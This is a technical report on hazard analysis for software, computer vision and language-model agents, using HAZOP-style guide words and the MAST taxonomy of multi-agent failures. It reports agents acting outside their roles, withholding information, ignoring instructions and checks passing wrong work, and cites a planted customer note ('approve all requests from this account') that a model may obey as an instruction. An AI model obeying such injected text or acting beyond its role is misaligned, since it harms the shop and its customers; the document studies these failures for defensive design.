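John McDermid, David Pumfrey and colleagues at the University of York based their approach on HAZOP and first published it in 1994. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) presents it as Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). The analyst follows the flows of information between the parts of a software design and applies five guide words to each flow: omission, commission, early, late and value.

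The York group took these words from existing classifications of how a computer service can fail. They treat each part of a system as providing a service to other parts. A service can fail in its provision (omission and commission), its timing (early and late) or its value. In 1990 Andrea Bondavalli and Luca Simoncini, two Italian computer scientists, had divided value failures into *coarse* ones, which the receiver can recognise as wrong, and *subtle* ones, which it can't. A refund of minus £30 is a coarse failure, while a refund of £30 that should have been £20 is subtle and will be a silent failure unless something else in the system catches it.

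Lecture slides from the University of Bremen (2015) define four of the words for software.

- *Omission*: the system produces no output when it should.
- *Commission*: the system produces an output "when a perfect system would have produced none". The data may be correct, as when it sends the same value twice.
- *Early*: the output comes before it should. The slides add that this really applies only to periodic outputs, since output before input is meaningless in most systems.
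- *Late*: the output comes after it should, for example because of excessive delay.

The remark about "early" probably doesn't hold for language models. A conventional function will often stop with an error if an input is missing, but a model call will often produce a decision even without the customer's notes. Producing an output before its input arrives is therefore a realistic failure for an agent.

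The five general words still need translating for each design. Pumfrey did this for MASCOT 3, a notation for real-time software. Parts of a MASCOT 3 design communicate through protocols such as the *pool*, which behaves like a store that other parts read from. If an update reaches a pool late, a part that reads the pool before it arrives gets the old value and no sign that anything is wrong. The refund agent's out-of-date bank account is the same kind of failure. It is an omission or a late event for whatever should have updated the notes, and a value failure for the decision call that reads them.

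Pumfrey describes four main case studies, for which the aircraft maker British Aerospace provided projects and staff time. In the second, he compared SHARD's results with those of earlier analyses, then revised the working practices and the technical approach. In the third, he brought failures of the operating system and the hardware into the same analysis and revised the guide words themselves, so a list derived from theory still needed correction in use. The trials are better evidence that engineers can work with SHARD than that it finds most possible failures, because Pumfrey was testing his own method and nobody knows the true number of possible failures in a real project. Guide words are still used for software. VDA (2025), from the German car industry association, includes a HAZOP of a door-opener app among its worked examples.

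The five failures that were hard to place in the refund agent now all have a named prompt:

| Failure in the refund agent | Spacecraft prompt | SHARD word |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds the kettle, forgets the toaster and closes the case | Omission | Omission |
| Cancels the customer's next order | Incorrect logic or event | Commission |
| Applies the 90-day rule to an undamaged kettle | Incorrect value | Value |
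| Sends the same refund twice | Duplicated value | Commission |
| Sends the right amount to another customer | Incorrect value | Value |

### Why five words can cover everything

Besides examples, the case for SHARD's words includes an argument that no failure can fall outside them. The best-known basis for this argument is a 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr. They define a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, and they divide such deviations into failures of timing and failures of content.

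Suppose the specification says when an output is required. A required output must arrive between times *a* and *b*, and its content must belong to a set *C* of acceptable contents. The possibilities are as follows.

1. No output is required. If none arrives, the service is correct. If one arrives, that is a commission.
2. An output is required and none arrives. That is an omission.
3. An output is required and arrives at time *t*. If *t* is before *a* it is early, and if *t* is after *b* it is late.
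4. An output is required and arrives between *a* and *b*. If its content belongs to *C* the service is correct, and if not, that is a value failure.

The five words therefore cover every case. The same pattern appears in lists that nobody derived this way. The FAA's list of computing hardware faults includes wrong file writing, no file writing and untimely file writing, and the same three faults for interrupts and for data in memory.

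The guide words overlap. An output can be both late and wrong, and a late output is an omission to anyone who has stopped waiting for it. When a payment is made twice, one payment is a correct delivery and the other is a commission.

The argument also concerns one delivery at a time, so the list no longer includes "intermittent", which can only describe a series of decisions. An analyst who relies on the five words should therefore also ask whether each failure happens every time. This matters more for a model call than for most programs, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

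### Programs that did what the specification said

The proof depends entirely on *a*, *b* and *C*, which come from the specification. If the specification is wrong, a program can follow it exactly and still cause an accident.

Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, describe a case that matches the probable cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Sensors on the landing legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could cut the engines. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded, but the software requirements didn't include this. The engineers had set the routine that read the sensors to start early, to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

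An Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after a failure of the same kind. According to slides from SBESC, a Brazilian conference on computing systems, the basic logic allowed reverse thrust only if both main wheels bore weight. It allowed the air brakes and wheel brakes if the wheels were spinning faster than 72 knots, or if the aircraft was below 10 feet with weight on both wheels. When the aircraft touched down, it did not have weight on both wheels and the wheels were spinning too slowly, so at first the crew had neither reverse thrust nor brakes. The systems had functioned to specification, and the slides call the result a failure "against intent".

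Both programs met their written requirements, so they failed only by the standard of what their designers wanted. By that standard, the lander's failure was a commission, because it cut the engines when a perfect system would have left them running, and the A320's was an omission. Avizienis and his colleagues accept that a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe the intended function. The claim that the guide words are exhaustive therefore still holds, but the analyst must compare the output with an intention that nobody has fully written down.

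Guide words can still help in this position if the analyst applies them to inputs as well as outputs. Applying "incorrect value" to the lander's leg sensors raises the question of what the software should do if they signal a landing that hasn't happened. The requirements didn't cover this case, and an analyst who asked the question would have found that gap.

### When nobody has specified the answer

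Some outputs of a model call have a clear acceptable set. The only acceptable order number is the one the customer gave, and any other is a value failure. For the refund decision, the shop's rough standard is what trained staff would decide, which defines *C* only where the staff agree.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two trained employees decide 100 requests separately and agree on 90. The decision call differs from their shared answer in 6 of those 90, and these are clear value failures. The other 10 requests have no settled answer, so the failure rate is between 6% and 16%, depending on a policy the shop has not yet made. Testing the model on the same requests again would not narrow the range. For a request such as "write the customer a friendly reply", there may be no agreed set of correct replies at all, and an analyst who writes "value" on the worksheet has recorded little more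 than that the reply could be bad.

Even where *C* is clear, "value" covers every possible wrong content. If the decision call could only return pay, refuse or refer, there would be two wrong answers per request and an analyst could examine both. If it also sets an amount in whole pence from nothing to £500, there are 50,001 possible amounts. If it writes a paragraph of reasons, nobody can list all the wrong paragraphs. The five words are exhaustive largely because "value" covers so much, but it doesn't show which of those errors are dangerous.

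The shop can partly make up for this by writing down conditions that every correct decision must meet, even though it cannot list the correct decisions. For example, the refund must not exceed the price paid, and any policy clause the decision cites must exist. An output that breaks any of these conditions is wrong, but it can still be wrong if it meets them all. The refund for an undamaged kettle, for instance, could be for the right amount and cite a real clause.

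To apply "commission", the analyst also needs a specification of what the agent was not supposed to do. Instructions to an agent mostly describe the task and seldom list everything outside it. NASA tells analysts in its handbook to identify both "must work functions" and "must not work functions". For the refund agent, the "must not work functions" might include cancelling orders, changing addresses and writing to other customers.

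The prompts also help find gaps in the specification, which is much of what Lutz and Woodhouse used them for. Applying "absent value" to the delivery date raises the question of what the decision call should do when the retriever finds no date. Staff would probably telephone the courier, which the agent can't do, so the shop has to choose a rule, such as referring every undated case to a person. Until it does, the model will probably decide these cases anyway, and nobody will be able to say whether its decisions are failures.

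## Computer vision: guide words applied to a learned component

The guide word "value" is too broad to point to any particular wrong answer, so an analyst can learn more by asking what in the input would cause one. Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology listed such causes for computer vision, then compared the list with real test data.

Even at 640 by 480 pixels, the number of possible greyscale images has about 740,000 digits, so nobody can test a program on all of them. Developers use fixed collections of images, called datasets, instead. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues observed that programs with high scores on public datasets often perform rather poorly in the real world. To choose tests better, they set out to list the conditions that a good dataset should contain.

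### From a scene to a list of hazards

Zendel and his colleagues chose HAZOP over FMEA because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because they valued guide words as a source of ideas. They traced the flow of information through the system, as analysts of a chemical plant would trace its pipes. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera. The camera turns it into digital data, which an algorithm uses to infer something about the scene. Information can be lost or distorted at every step, and the analysts defined a hazard as any circumstance that causes such loss or distortion. In FMEA terms, these hazards are causes, and the failure mode is the wrong output that follows. The analysts recorded each hazard at the step where it first arises, even if the error shows up only at the end.

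They divided this flow into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described the locations with 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. To the seven basic HAZOP words they added five for space, such as "spatial periodic" and "in front of/behind", and five for time, such as "faster/slower". Crossing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations.

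For each location, at least three people worked through the combinations separately, wrote down what each combination could mean and what would follow, and then met to compare results. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, this took nine experts a year. Some combinations meant nothing ("close" does not apply to a camera's electronics), and others had several meanings. The final list had 947 entries.

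Here are two of those entries, for an algorithm that estimates distance using images from two cameras. The fence and the wall are illustrations added for this report.

| Step | Uniform surface | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Location and parameter | Single object, texture | Group of objects, positions |
| Guide word | No | Spatial periodic |
| Deviation | The object has no texture | The objects stand at regular intervals |
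| Visible condition | A surface that looks the same all over, such as a blank wall | Similar objects in a regular pattern, such as fence posts |
| Hazard | The algorithm finds no reliable match between the two images | The algorithm confuses one object with another |

A stereo vision algorithm looks for the same point in the left and right images. The nearer the point is, the further it shifts between the two images. On a blank wall, every patch resembles its neighbours, so the algorithm can't tell which patches match. On a fence, it may match a post in one image with the next post along in the other and return a wrong distance. The fence error is probably harder to catch because the match looks convincing.

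### What the datasets contained

Six vision experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo vision. They ruled out 552 and could not decide on the other 106 from images alone. They then searched three popular datasets for at least one example of each relevant hazard. The two Middlebury datasets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows roads.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
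|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the hazards they found involved too much light, too little light, a lack of texture or one object hiding another. Many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the camera's sensor were missing from all three datasets.

To test whether the hazards increased errors, the experts outlined the affected regions and ran six stereo algorithms. They counted a pixel as wrong if its match was off by more than two pixels. Across the 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of similar size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the regions does not explain the difference. In a later statistical test with 100 random boxes per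 region, the difference was significant overall but not for one of the six algorithms.

All six algorithms are old and use hand-designed matching rules, so these ratios do not indicate how current systems would perform. The method is more interesting, but the experiment supports it only in part. It shows that experts with the list can identify difficult regions. It does not show how much the guide words contributed, because there was no second group of experts working from experience alone.

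The KITTI scores also leave out some of the hardest pixels. A laser scanner measured the true distances, and reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials disrupted the scanner as well as the algorithms, which is another common-cause failure. Only 37% of the pixels in the outlined regions had a true distance, compared with 46% in the images as a whole.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) reported a more practical problem in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*: different analysts read the same general entry in very different ways. They therefore rewrote the entries for stereo vision to state what must be visible in the image. For example, "Medium is optically thicker than expected" became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, 117 remained. They found 48 of these in a wider group of datasets and 50 in none of them.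 The other 19 were presumably those they dropped because the experts disagreed, the region was too small or the true distances were missing.

The larger datasets did not contain many more hazards. Three of the datasets each had over 1,000 images and contained 16 of the listed hazards, while the Middlebury datasets had about 60 images in total and contained 14. An agent's developers could similarly build a large test set out of ordinary requests and still miss many hazards.

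The images with hazards were concentrated among the difficult ones for every algorithm and dataset. One algorithm in the 2017 tests, MC-CNN, was a neural network that had learned from examples how to compare patches. The analysts did not need to know anything about its internal workings to predict what would give it trouble.

### Why the inputs are easier to analyse than the network

Six of the seven locations are outside the algorithm, and the seventh is the algorithm itself, treated as a generic processing step. This probably explains much of the method's success, because a guide word names a deviation from something that somebody intended. People can say what a camera should deliver or what a road normally looks like, but they can't say in the same way what the third layer of a neural network should output.

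In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) applied guide words to the inside of a neural network. They analysed an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by camera, at the levels of the whole system, the model's development and the model's interior. They propose treating each layer of a small network, or each block of layers in a larger one, as a HAZOP node. They also added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable".

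Qi and colleagues' entries for the development process are specific enough to act on. For example, they apply "wrong" to labelling to identify the failure that people mislabel images, and they propose checking the labels. In their entry for the inside of the model, "wrong extracting" leads to "wrong outputs", the cause is badly chosen settings, and one remedy is to search for the responsible layer. An engineer could have written that entry without a guide word. Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guide words is quite subjective, and that experts may use different words for the same cause.

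Other researchers have mostly kept to the inputs and the data. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) sets reliability requirements for vision components and uses the Austrian list to decide which image distortions matter for safety. Defocus blur qualifies, for instance, because it changes the camera's focus. The list had by then grown to 1,470 entries, 954 of them about images, but the tests used only eight distortions. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes applying "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data that developers collect for driving systems, which can expose gaps such as a lack of pedestrians at night. It warns that the work is laborious and depends on expert judgement.

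Colin Chambers, a scientist at Britain's workplace safety regulator, thinks AI needs its own guide words. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and applies them to a self-driving factory vehicle in a conceptual worksheet that is not the regulator's policy. Under "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space. The Austrian analysts had already applied "close" to reflectance and found a very similar hazard, in which the algorithm mistakes a mirrored scene for a real one. Their method is more useful to a tester because it specifies what to put in front of the camera.

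"Overconfidence" likewise seems to be the old guide word "more" applied to the model's confidence. "Drift" is a better addition, because an analyst who considers one output at a time could easily miss performance that worsens over time, for example because the surroundings have changed.

### The inputs to a model call

The same technique should work for a language model, because everything the model receives in a call can be read. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) already lists HAZOP and FMEA among the risk management strategies for systems built on language models. The table below treats five inputs to the refund agent's decision call as locations, and suggests parameters and gives a worked example for each.

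| Input | Parameters | Guide word and parameter | Condition in the input | Possible wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rules, order, wording | "As well as" with rules | An old 28-day limit is still there beside the 30-day limit | Refuses a request made on day 29 |
| Retrieved text | Amount, date, source, similarity of passages | "More" with similarity | Refund policies for six countries, in almost the same words | Applies another country's policy |
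| Conversation history | Length, order, speaker | "Other than" with speaker | The agent's own guess that the kettle broke in the post appears as the customer's statement | Applies the 90-day rule |
| Tool description | Purpose, units, meaning of fields | "Reverse" with meaning | A field called "exclude postage" in fact adds postage | Refunds postage that the shop meant to keep |
| Output format | Allowed answers, length, order | "Less" with allowed answers | The form offers only "pay" and "refuse" | Decides a doubtful case that staff should see |

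The six similar policies are the text equivalent of the fence posts, because the model has several good candidates and the wrong one fits almost as well as the right one. The condition in the output format is easy to overlook because the fault is in what the shop asked for, and every answer on the form would look valid.

These 16 parameters and the seven basic HAZOP words make 112 combinations for a single model call. An analyst may also want a sixth location for interactions, as the Austrian group had for groups of objects. For example, a customer note containing the words "approve all requests from this account" is harmless in a filing cabinet, but the model may follow it as an instruction when it appears in a prompt.

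Choosing the parameters takes judgement. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations explodes if analysts go into too much detail. Giving the job to a language model is not yet safe without review. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models produced were semantically valid.

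Each condition in the table can become a test. Text has an advantage over photographs here, because the shop can run the same request with and without the condition and change nothing else. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff have agreed on the right decision for 100 requests, and that the decision call gets 5 wrong with one country's policy in the prompt and 11 wrong with all six. The error rate is 2.2 times as high with all six. But if 4 requests go wrong both times, then 7 go wrong only with the six policies and 1 only with the single policy. If the extra policies made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time, so the shop should test more requests before it rewrites the retriever. It should also repeat each run, since a model call can fail intermittently.

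Under some conditions, a system should decline to decide. In their 2017 list of missing tests, Zendel and colleagues separated border cases, where the algorithm should still produce a meaningful answer, from negative test cases, where it should fail in a defined way, such as marking part of the image as invalid. A cracked lens and a camera between two facing mirrors are both negative cases. For the refund agent, a negative case might be two delivery records with different dates, where the only correct output is to refer the request to staff.

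### Conditions that nobody can describe

The analysts could list only conditions that they could put into words. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes the real-world conditions that can trigger poor performance as infinite and impossible to cover by hand. The problem is worse for learned models. An expert can imagine fog and mirrors because they give people trouble too, but a neural network can also change its answer because of a small, calculated disturbance to the pixels that a person would not notice. Qi and colleagues' word "perturbed" reminds the analyst that such attacks exist, but it doesn't help identify which disturbance would succeed.

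Language models have sensitivities of this kind too. For example, Liu and colleagues found that a prompt's wording affects the reuse of idempotency keys. An analyst might eventually find this effect by applying guide words to the instruction's wording, but "wording" is as broad a term as "value".

A partial remedy is to start from the failures. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, use statistical tests to pick out the relevant scenes, ask experts what conditions in those scenes might be responsible, add the suggestions to a probabilistic model, and test again. The shop could do much the same with the requests on which the decision call and the staff disagreed, but someone would still have to recognise what the failures have in common. If nobody can, the shop can at least keep those requests as tests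 and rerun them whenever the model or the prompt changes.

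## Fourteen observed multi-agent failures sorted by guide word

Researchers can also find failure modes by collecting runs that went wrong and naming what happened in them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from a group at UC Berkeley and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, identifies 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, in which several model calls with different roles pass messages to one another. The list is called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST is a fairer test of the hardware list than the refund agent was, because its failures were observed rather than invented to suit an example.

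### How the researchers built MAST

They started by collecting more than 150 *traces*, the full transcripts of runs, from five systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with agents playing its roles. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each handle one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general framework for building agents, and the researchers ran it on mathematics problems.

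Annotators with experience of agent systems then read the traces without a prepared list. They labelled whatever went wrong, compared each new label with the earlier ones, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces. This took each annotator more than 20 hours.

To test the definitions, three annotators labelled the same five traces separately. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

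κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators split, merged and rewrote the modes over three rounds, and their kappa reached 0.88. By then they had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements, so newcomers with only the written definitions might agree less.

Reading thousands of lines per trace is slow, so the researchers also had o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, apply the labels. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77, and 0.79 in a test on two systems that were not used to build the list. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, so most of the labels behind its percentages presumably come from a model.

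Suppose the expert and the model each find a certain mode in 10% of traces. They would agree on 82% of traces by chance (0.1² + 0.9²), so a kappa of 0.77 means that they agree on about 96%. But both find the mode in only 7.9% of traces, so the model misses about a fifth of the expert's findings, and the expert would reject about a fifth of the model's. Ranking two modes whose shares differ by one percentage point therefore makes little sense.

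The traces came from GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, models released in 2023 and 2024. In an early version of the work, six systems running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages in MAST are a poor guide to how often each failure happens now, though the list of failure modes is probably less out of date.

### The fourteen modes

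The shares below are from the October 2025 version. They are shares of all the labels, so they add up to 100% even though one run can have several labels. The last two columns are this reference's own sorting and are not part of MAST.

| MAST mode | What happens | Share | Seven conditions | SHARD word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | An agent repeats finished steps without progress | 15.7% | Stuck | Commission |
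| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% | Stuck | Commission |
| No or incomplete verification | Nothing checks the output, or a check covers only part of it | 8.2% | Late, or never | Omission |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with an ambiguous request | 6.8% | Late, or never | Omission |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on relevant information | 0.8% | Late, or never | Omission |
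| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses track of earlier messages | 2.8% | Lost | Omission |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning | 13.2% | Other | Value |
| Disobey task specification | An agent ignores an explicit instruction | 11.8% | Other | Value |
| Incorrect verification | A check accepts wrong output | 9.1% | Other | Value |
| Task derailment | An agent drifts away from its task | 7.4% | Other | Commission |
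| Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% | Other | Omission |
| Conversation reset | An agent restarts the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% | Other | Commission |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% | Other | Value |
| Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% | Other | Commission |

In this sorting, "stuck" covers 28.1% of the labels, "late, or never" 15.8% and "lost" 2.8%. The remaining 53.3% fall under "other". SHARD's five words cover all the labels, with 39.2% under commission, 36.0% under value and 24.8% under omission.

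The percentages have changed between versions. An earlier version attributed 41.77% of failures to system design (the first of MAST's three groups), 36.94% to coordination between agents and 21.30% to checking. The later shares are 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the older set. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents the newer shares as rates across its own agents' runs, but they match MAST's to the decimal place, so they should not count as a replication.

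### Disputed placements

Several modes could reasonably go under a different guide word. Failing to ask for clarification, for example, is an omission, but it also makes the agent's next action premature, because the agent lacks information it needs to start. An analyst could record both problems, as with the refund agent's late customer notes, and write one rule that makes the agent ask and another that stops it from acting on an incomplete request.

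"No or incomplete verification" combines two failure modes. A check that never runs is an omission, while a check that covers only half the output is degraded. "Task derailment" is a commission if the analyst looks at the unrequested work and an omission if they look at the unfinished task. "Unaware of termination conditions" describes a cause. An observer sees that the agents keep talking, but the cause could equally be that nobody told them when to stop.

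Among the failure modes whose classification is disputable, "disobey task specification" has the largest share of labels. Output that lacks one of five required features is degraded in the ordinary sense, but the word fits poorly when the agent builds the wrong program. Moving this whole mode to "degraded", and premature termination to "lost", would still leave 35.3% of the labels under "other".

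### Stopping failures

Step repetition, unawareness of termination conditions and premature termination together make up 34.3% of the labels, so questions from just a few guide words, those about timing and stopping, lead to about a third of what the annotators recorded.

But the military list covers only part of this third. MAST's premature termination means stopping too early, while "premature operation" in MIL-STD-1629A covers only starting. An analyst who matched the two by name would examine the conditions for starting an agent instead of the faulty decision to end the run. Without premature termination, the share that the named conditions cover falls to 28.1%.

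The early stop also fits SHARD's guide words a little awkwardly. It is an omission if the analyst considers the missing work, but "early" if the analyst considers the message that declares the work finished. The second view is probably more useful to whoever writes the orchestrator, because a program can intercept that message. For example, the orchestrator could keep a refund case open until every item in the customer's request has a decision.

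Fixing one of the two stopping failures can also cause the other. A limit of 20 steps will end a run that is looping, but it will also cut off a run that needs 22. An analyst who considers only "stuck" may add the limit and create early stops.

No mode falls under "late" or "intermittent", probably because of how the researchers worked. A transcript shows the order of messages better than the delay between them, and annotators who label one run at a time cannot see that the same task succeeded in another run. A mode that is missing from MAST may therefore still occur in the systems.

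### Failures of content

Reasoning that doesn't match the action, ignored input and incorrect verification together account for 24.2% of the labels, and none of the named hardware conditions suggests them. The first is the most common of the three. In the refund agent, the decision call might write that the kettle is undamaged and the 30 days have passed, then select "pay". If the checking call flagged that decision and the decision call returned it unchanged, the failure would be ignored input. Passing the decision would be incorrect verification by the checking call.

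"Value" covers all three, but MAST's names are more helpful because an analyst can see from them what to compare. To catch the mismatch, the analyst has to compare the reason with the decision, which a second model call could do with little compute and without knowing the refund policy. Incorrect verification can only be detected with evidence from outside the checker.

The shop's extra prompts would also cover most of the 53.3% under "other". "Wrong content" would cover 36.0% and "not requested" would cover 11.1% (derailment, the reset and the agent outside its role). The remaining 6.2% is premature termination, so the shop should add "stops early" to its list.

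*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that MAST concerns mistakes made at design time, such as ambiguous prompts and poorly defined roles, and that silent failures need a separate account. This division seems too sharp. A checker that approves wrong work raises no alarm, so incorrect verification is a silent failure. The annotators could recognise it because they read the whole run afterwards, which the shop will not usually do for a £30 refund.

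### Newer models on IT incidents

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST to label 310 traces of newer models on ITBench, a set of tests in which an agent investigates faults in computer systems. Three of the researchers had also worked on MAST, so this is more a further use of the taxonomy than an independent check of it.

| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Modes per failed trace | Traces with lost history |
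|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Recall here is the proportion of the correct answers that the agent included in its own. The weaker models failed in more ways per run, so MAST's shares need to be converted before they can be used as probabilities. The proportion of failed runs that contain a mode is its share of the labels multiplied by the average number of modes per failed run. A mode with a 10% share would appear in 26% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 53% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

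Some Kimi-K2 runs ended just before the solution, while others went on indefinitely. Sebin and colleagues report that premature termination rose by 46% and unawareness of termination conditions by 43%, apparently in failed runs compared with successful ones. A worksheet therefore needs separate lines for "early stop" and "stuck", even when both apply to the same model. Sebin and colleagues recommend putting the stopping rules and a loop detector outside the model.

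Reasoning–action mismatch was even more common, appearing in 92% of Kimi-K2's failures and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, compared with 31% for Gemini-3-Flash. These rates suggest that failures of content remained a major problem in models newer than those studied for MAST.

Some of MAST's modes turned out to be harmless in this setting. Step repetition, the most common mode in MAST, appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's *successful* runs. An agent can have good reason to repeat a step, just as an engineer who has restarted a server checks the same reading several times to see whether it recovers. The agent is "stuck" only if it keeps checking after the answer has settled. To tell harmless repetition from the kind that causes failure, researchers have to label successful runs as well as failed ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only conversations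 that ended in a wrong answer, which suits a study of how errors spread between agents but doesn't allow this comparison.

Even the comparison with successful runs leaves doubt about whether incorrect verification causes failure. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure, but also list it among the flaws a run can recover from. Both could be true if poor checks are common in successful runs and somewhat more common in failed ones. A difficult incident might also produce both a bad check and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

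### Faults that developers reported and fixed

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) built the catalogue in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* from the public records of 40 software projects for building or running agents, rather than from transcripts. They gathered 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes, using GPT-4.1 to filter out items that were not about bugs. They then drew a random sample of 385, the standard size for estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, rounded up). They read every item in the sample and derived 34 types of fault in 14 categories, which they grouped under four parts of an agent system.

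| Part of the system | Faults | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Connection to the model and its provider (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Misread or unchecked inputs (59) |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Files, databases and other shared resources (21) |
| Infrastructure | 155 | Software dependencies and installation (72) |

These add up to 370, while the list of symptoms adds up to 352 and the list of root causes to 361. Shah and colleagues do not explain the gaps, so their percentages are best read as approximate.

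In FMEA terms, their faults and root causes are both causes, and their symptoms are closer to failure modes. The hardware words fit these symptoms much better than they fit MAST. Crashes and uncaught errors, which belong under "lost", make up about 32% of the symptoms. Another 17% are failures to build or install, so the program never operated. Data that a later part could not read or accept accounts for 23%. These are value failures, but mostly coarse ones that the receiving program detects.

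Unusual agent behaviour makes up only 7% of the symptoms, though this class includes repeated steps, agents acting outside their roles, lost context and coordination failures, which together cover much of MAST. Different failures are common in the two catalogues because they draw on different records. A developer who finds a crash can report it and fix the code, but a model's bad judgement may leave nothing to fix. A program that won't install, on the other hand, never produces a transcript for an annotator to read.

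Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners about their list. Most (122) thought it broadly reflected their experience, and the fault types scored an average of 3.97 out of 5 for relevance. A high score shows that the listed faults are real, but people can easily overlook faults missing from a list, and Shah and colleagues say the survey does not establish that theirs is complete.

The written comments reveal more about this. Practitioners mentioned output that "looks correct but is logically wrong", breakdowns between agents, cases stuck waiting for human approval, and agents that kept calling services after solving the task. The guide words "value" and "stuck" would have led an analyst to most of these failures before anyone built the system.

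### What a catalogue adds

A catalogue of failures can show how often each one occurs, which guide words cannot. For the refund agent, there is no reason to rank "stuck" above "intermittent" until somebody counts the failures of each kind. The ranking should also account for cost, since a repeated search may cost a fraction of a penny and a single wrong decision may cost the price of a kettle.

It can also help fill in the cause column. Shah and colleagues found that 26 of 28 installation errors came from changes in other software the project depended on, and that 12 of 24 cases of unusual agent behaviour came from difficulty tracking the system's state. The second pattern rests on few cases, but it suggests where a developer could look first.

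The main weakness of a catalogue is that it contains only failures somebody has already seen in the systems they examined. Cemri and colleagues kept reading until no new modes appeared, but they did not claim to have found every one. MAST has no separate mode for answers in the wrong format, which *MASLab* (2025) reports caused more than half of the errors on two sets of problems when a small model ran a system called AgentVerse. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimating a probability settled on a midpoint, a failure that "does not map cleanly to a single MAST entry".

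A change in a system's design can also make a catalogue out of date. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their own private records instead of sharing one workspace. It reports that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset, which together account for 20.7% of MAST's labels, do not occur among these agents as MAST defines them. Other failures occur instead, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

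Each of these failures fits a guide word. The wrong format and the midpoint are value failures, and the undiscovered ability is an omission. But an analyst would think of that omission only after listing "finding another agent" as a function of the system. For the midpoint, the guide word "value" would have led the analyst to consider a wrong probability, but not why several agents might agree on one.

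The shop can therefore use the guide words first and then check MAST for anything missing from the worksheet. MAST would add two modes. In the first, a customer who bought two kettles might ask for a refund on "the kettle", and the reading call might pick one without requesting clarification. The second is a mismatch between the decision call's reason and its action. MAST has no clear place for two failures that the worksheet does include, the late receipt and the payment to another customer's account. Most of its traces come from agents writing code or solving set problems, where a slow reply does little damage. Researchers can study how agents handle a late reply by delaying one themselves instead of waiting for one to appear in a transcript.

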